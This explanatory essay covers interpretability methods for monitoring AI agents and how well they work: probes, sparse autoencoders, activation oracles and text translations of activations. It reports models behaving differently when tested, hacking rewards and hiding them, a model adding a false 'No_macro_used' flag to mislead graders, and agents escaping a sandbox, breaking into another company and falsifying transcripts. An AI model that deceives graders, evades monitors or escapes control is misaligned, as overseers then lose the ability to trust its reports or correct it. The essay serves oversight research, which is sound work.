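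Ordinary probes do the first step. They detect that the activity at one word represents Greg and the activity at another represents the job of nurse, which gives a list of people and a list of jobs. To match them up, Feng and colleagues look for a binding subspace, a set of directions along which the vectors for "Greg" and "nurse" are similar but those for "Greg" and "physicist" are not. Suppose the subspace has two dimensions and the words have the following coordinates, which are invented. The table gives the inner product of each pair:

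| | nurse (0.9, 0) | physicist (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Greg (1, 0.1) | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| Laura (0, 1) | 0 | 0.90 |

Each person goes with the job that has the larger inner product, so Greg is the nurse and Laura the physicist.

Earlier probes tested whole propositions. In one task from *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), texts described changes to the contents of beakers of coloured liquid. The researchers wrote every possible state of a beaker as a sentence, encoded each sentence with a language model, and had a classifier choose the sentence that best matched the model's activity at the words that first described the beaker. This is manageable for a beaker, but 1,000 people and 1,000 jobs would require comparing a million sentences. A propositional probe only has to recognise 2,000 words and use one binding subspace. Goodale and Mascarenhas's grammar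 has the same advantage over their lookup table.

Feng and colleagues trained their probes on simple English templates, and the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. They then tested the probes in cases where a model's answers don't match what it has read, because the input contains planted instructions, the model has a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off), or the model shows gender bias. In all three cases, the propositions the probes recovered stayed true to the input. Feng and colleagues infer that language models often represent their input correctly even when they answer incorrectly.

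This is encouraging for anyone who wants a faithful reading of what a model has inferred, but it also limits what an overseer can learn from that reading. Suppose an invoice contains planted text that makes the payments agent send Carol's money to Bill. A propositional probe might still correctly show that the company owes Carol 900 dollars, but that wouldn't reveal where the money is about to go. The overseer would have to compare the proposition with the transfer and treat a mismatch as a warning.

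The probes also detect only the kinds of fact that researchers have listed in advance, so a probe for jobs and names wouldn't detect a plan to hide a payment. In the 2024 version of their paper, Feng and colleagues describe the test setting as a closed world with a fixed set of predicates and properties.

### When the facts change

A payments agent has to track balances that change after every transfer. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested a similar ability with seven boxes, each holding up to three objects, and a series of operations that changed their contents. The researchers trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of 100 objects. In Llama 3.1 70B, the activity at the last word did not consistently encode the contents of all the boxes.

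Such scores can be misleading because an object can be in only one box, so a classifier that always answers "not in this box" is right for at least six of the seven. The negative result is still consistent with Wu and colleagues' small network, which could follow a chain of assignments without storing a full table of variables. A large model may likewise work out the contents of a box only when it needs them. An overseer who expected to find an up-to-date record in the agent's activity might find only the scattered information from which the agent can work out the current state.

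Some newer tools still combine small readings but omit the binding step. According to SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026), researchers are developing a system called GAVEL that detects elements such as "create content" and "personal information" in a model's activity. Users combine these elements into logical rules, for example to catch someone using the model to write phishing emails. The researchers hope users will share their rules, as network administrators already do with rules for detecting attacks. Because GAVEL analyzes activity instead of words, it should work across languages and when someone rewords a request to get past a filter.

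A rule that only checks whether two elements are active doesn't capture how they are related, which is the problem Chalmers raised about "kill" and "humans". An email that asks for someone's password and one that warns people never to share passwords could both activate the same elements. This may be acceptable for a first filter, since a person can review the cases it flags.

### Sparse autoencoders

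A probe can only find what its designers thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder learns its own list of patterns, called features, from a large sample of a model's activity. It approximates each activation vector h as

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here b is a constant vector, each d is the direction of one feature, and each a measures how active that feature is. There can be far more features than h has dimensions, but training pushes most of the a's to zero on any given input. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give the feature a label, such as "overdue invoices".

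This sum, like the simplest code for "cats chase dogs", doesn't record who chases whom unless the autoencoder learns a separate feature for each word in each role.

The approximation also leaves an error. Researchers often measure it by inserting the approximate vector into the model and checking how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. With L for the model's normal prediction loss, L* for the loss after the replacement, and L₀ for the loss when they set the vector to zero, the share of performance that survives is

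(L₀ − L*) / (L₀ − L)

If the losses were 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the approximation and 12 with zeros, the score would be 98%, even though a model with a loss of 2.2 could be much less capable than one with a loss of 2.0.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping to turn any activation vector into a readable form. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team found designs with smaller errors but couldn't say how small an error needed to be for any particular purpose, and that it learned much more once it tried to use the features.

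One test compared ordinary probes with classifiers that used only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder-based classifiers mostly did no better on unfamiliar kinds of input, although the team had expected them to, because a classifier built from meaningful concepts should rely less on coincidences in its training data. Results were similarly poor for unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model. A readable list of features may lack information that a classifier needs, whereas an ordinary probe can use the model's whole activation vector, including whatever the autoencoder leaves out.

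Single features can still be useful even if the list of a model's features is incomplete or contains errors. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They found that features for detecting harm interacted with a refusal feature to draw the model's attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

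Researchers at Anthropic still use the method, and Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, call it a valuable tool. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the company's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, examined features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic's researchers have also developed readouts that don't need a learned list of features. One of these, the Jacobian lens, estimates how small changes in a layer's activity would affect the model's output, and uses the average effect to read concepts from that layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report early results from a version that leaves out groups of activations that give noisy estimates. This version was better at revealing intermediate results that a model uses in its reasoning. But a list of concepts, like a list of features, has to be supplemented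 with an account of how its items fit together.

### DeepMind gives up on complete explanations

In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced that it no longer aimed for a near-complete reverse-engineering of networks. It would instead seek partial understanding that helps with specific safety problems, an approach it calls pragmatic interpretability. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had earlier worked out how a small network does modular addition, so he did not think such explanations were impossible in principle.

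The team's first reason was that near-complete explanations of large models still seemed far out of reach, while the field's practical successes had come from very incomplete ones. Rapid progress in AI had also created new opportunities to study worrying behaviour in real systems. Finally, the work on sparse autoencoders had convinced the team that researchers easily fool themselves unless they test each method on a task with a measurable result.

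*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* takes its main example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activity that represented this awareness, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They needed to find only that direction, without identifying a set of variables or a rule for combining them. The paper therefore recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompts, probes and reading a model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only when those fail.

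Nanda has also given up on interpretability as a source of guarantees. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he responds to the popular argument that a deceptive AI could fake its behaviour but not its thoughts. He says people who make this argument judge behavioural tests much more strictly than they judge interpretability.

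### The case for continuing

Critics think the new approach will lead researchers to choose the wrong projects. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers who try to understand a model's internals take on extra work and then have to compete with methods that avoid this work by ignoring the internals. If everyone judges the work by its score on a task, research that improves understanding without improving the score will disappear. One reader of the DeepMind post added that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories, least of all before the theories existed. Another answered that most progress comes from modest improvements, which could substantially reduce the risks from AI even if nobody fully understands intelligence.

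The DeepMind team says that full reverse engineering might work with more time and investment. The disagreement is partly about what the research is for. A pragmatic test can show that a probe detects fraud, but a plan such as Tegmark and Omohundro's also needs an account of everything else the network does.

Some researchers, including Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, are still trying to read a network like a program, with each weight describing the same effect in every context. Even a perfect list of features would not be enough, because a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles. Two unrelated features can then appear strongly connected, just as Bill's roles affected the reading of the recipient.

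Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant to the network's behaviour or make it worse. In the payments agent, an overseer might find a strong connection from "the invoice is in French" to "pay Bill" and suspect fraud, although the two features are never active together. Anthropic's researchers had already found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of tokens. To study a simpler case, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer language model and scored each connection by how much it changes the output and whether the change helps. If researchers could identify interference reliably, they could delete it and read the remaining connections. Gao and colleagues pursue the same goal with weight-sparse networks, keeping most weights at zero during training.

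### Asking a second model

The newest tools use a language model as the interpreter. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to accept another model's activation vectors as part of their input and answer questions about them. A user writes a question that includes placeholder symbols, such as question marks. After the oracle's second layer, each placeholder's vector h receives an activation vector v from the model under study:

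h_new = h + |h| · v / |v|

This rescales v to the length of h, so that vectors from different layers have a comparable effect.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, it answered questions about instructions that the model under study had received, such as which tone to adopt. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, it received the model's activity on some words and had to predict the words before or after them.

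Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models with secrets that the researchers knew. In one test, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads internals. The word never appeared in the text, so the oracle couldn't have copied it from the prompt. On models that followed hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that reads internals. On one of the three kinds of secret, a method that used only the model's outputs did better than the oracle.

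The wording of a question can also suggest an answer to the oracle, whatever the activity contains, as when an overseer asks "Is the agent planning to cheat Carol?" When Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles for *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, simple rewording changed the scores by up to ten percentage points. Asked about a conversation on electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) traces some of the weaknesses to the original training data. It proposes using better example conversations, text written by the model under study, and activity from several layers and words at once.

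### Translating without a question

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid the question altogether. They train one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains why the second copy is necessary. Nobody knows what the vector really encodes, so nobody can mark the description right or wrong, but anyone can measure how close the reconstruction comes. With ĥ for the reconstructed vector, h̄ for the average vector and E for an average over many examples, the score is

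1 − E|h − ĥ|² / E|h − h̄|²

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked the translations in ways that didn't depend on this score. One check involved early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The translations suggested that the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language.

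They could also edit a translation and use the reconstructing network to convert the edit into a change in the model's activity. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse. Such edits worked about half the time when applied strongly enough. In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions indicated that it would get a reward for even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the translation made it give odd numbers more often than a random change to its activity did.

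The most useful application so far may be detecting when a model thinks it is in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the model's internals at 50 random words from each response and checked whether any translation mentioned a test. At least one did in more than 5% of responses for 10 of 16 sets of test problems, and in 7 of those 10 sets the model's own text never did. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4%, from two conversations about designing tests. Making the test problems more realistic tended to lower the rate. The researchers can't check the model's true belief, so they use the measure to compare situations and don't treat it as a probability.

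### What a fluent translation proves

The translating network would write sentences even about a vector that held only a vague topic, because it is a language model and its first training examples were summaries of texts. So the sentences in its translations don't show that the model's activity consists of propositions. The network is also a far more powerful translation map than a rotation, so Sutter and colleagues' warning applies, and some of the structure in the translations may come from the map.

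Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model that had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers. Its training had included invented documents about an Oxford study of those flaws. An AI auditor that used text translations of the model's internal vectors could discover the cause of the behaviour without seeing the training data, while features from a sparse autoencoder revealed only individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. But the translating network had started as a copy of the same model, so it had also learned about the study. When a translation named the study, the detail could have come from the translating network rather than the vector. This hardly matters for an audit, since the knowledge was somewhere in the model, but it does matter to someone who wants to know what a particular vector contains.

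Paraphrasing a translation, shuffling its points or putting it into French made the reconstruction of the vector only slightly worse, so the two networks don't seem to rely on a private code hidden in the wording. However, a translation can have roughly the right meaning and still get facts wrong. Given a text about Korean historical records, the translator named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about a text's theme were more often true than claims about details. Removing a false claim hurt the reconstruction less than removing a true one, though only on average.

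An overseer of payments needs details, but these can be wrong even when the rest of a translation is right. The phrase "paying a supplier" may be reliable while the name that follows is invented. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to claims that recur in the translations of several neighbouring words, and they recommend confirming important claims by another method.

The edit from "reward" to "penalty" is the best evidence that the translations capture something like a proposition, because it named no particular answer and still changed which numbers the model gave. But a general signal that the obvious choice leads to something bad might have had the same effect. A more direct test would change only which person fills which role. Researchers could swap the names in the translation "Ann owes Carol money" and insert the resulting change in the vector into the payments agent. If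 the agent then treats Carol as the debtor, its activity at that point records who owes whom. If the swapped sentence produces nearly the same vector, the translator supplied the grammar of the original sentence.

Even if a tool correctly identified a proposition in an agent's internals, it would still be unclear whether the agent believes it. *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs* argues that this is largely an empirical question, and that a system will often track the truth because doing so helps it reach other goals. The log that Chalmers proposed would also need to distinguish belief from mere representation, since the agent might believe "Ann owes Carol money" or might have only read it in an email and doubt it.

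### Anthropic changes direction

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year after DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team previously aimed mainly to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. This proved difficult, but translating network activity into text was workable. The team now focuses on research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

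Lindsey's other reasons are that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. People who investigate such incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which its outputs may not reveal.

Anthropic now monitors its models in production using tools that translate their activity into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That caution is reasonable because published translations contain invented details. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that a translator can hallucinate the thoughts an overseer is trying to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to a given sentence. Training pressure can also make readings of a model's internals less reliable.

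A monitor can raise an alarm without describing the problem in sentences. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The company built probes that detect this signal while a model is running and use little enough compute to run on a large scale, though they only flag the behavior and don't explain it.

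### Symbols on the page

When a model writes out its reasoning, the symbols are outside the network, and an overseer can read them without a translation map. The text may leave out what determines the model's behaviour, but monitoring it can still be very useful. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its system for monitoring written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is OpenAI's own judgement of what would have happened, but it suggests that the agents' written reasoning contained enough evidence to trigger an alert.

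Newer models may write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting the reasoning into words. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models become able to do more steps internally, they need fewer written notes, such as running totals, and overseers lose the variables those notes contained. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops, and that researchers poorly understand the limits of many techniques.

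A model can also write readable symbols that are false. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a programming task without using macros, which are stored sequences of commands. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" to its program, set to "True". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' translations suggested that the model meant this to mislead whoever graded the work, although it never wrote that it intended to.

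The people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had almost nothing except text to work with. According to Henry, METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the safety research organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it couldn't rule out that it had missed better attempts. Neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions reading the model's activations. By the time of the investigation, METR could no longer run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Better tools might not have resolved the uncertainty, since the DeepMind team had warned that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over many steps in complex environments. But any tool for reading internals requires that someone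 has saved the model's activations or can still run the model.
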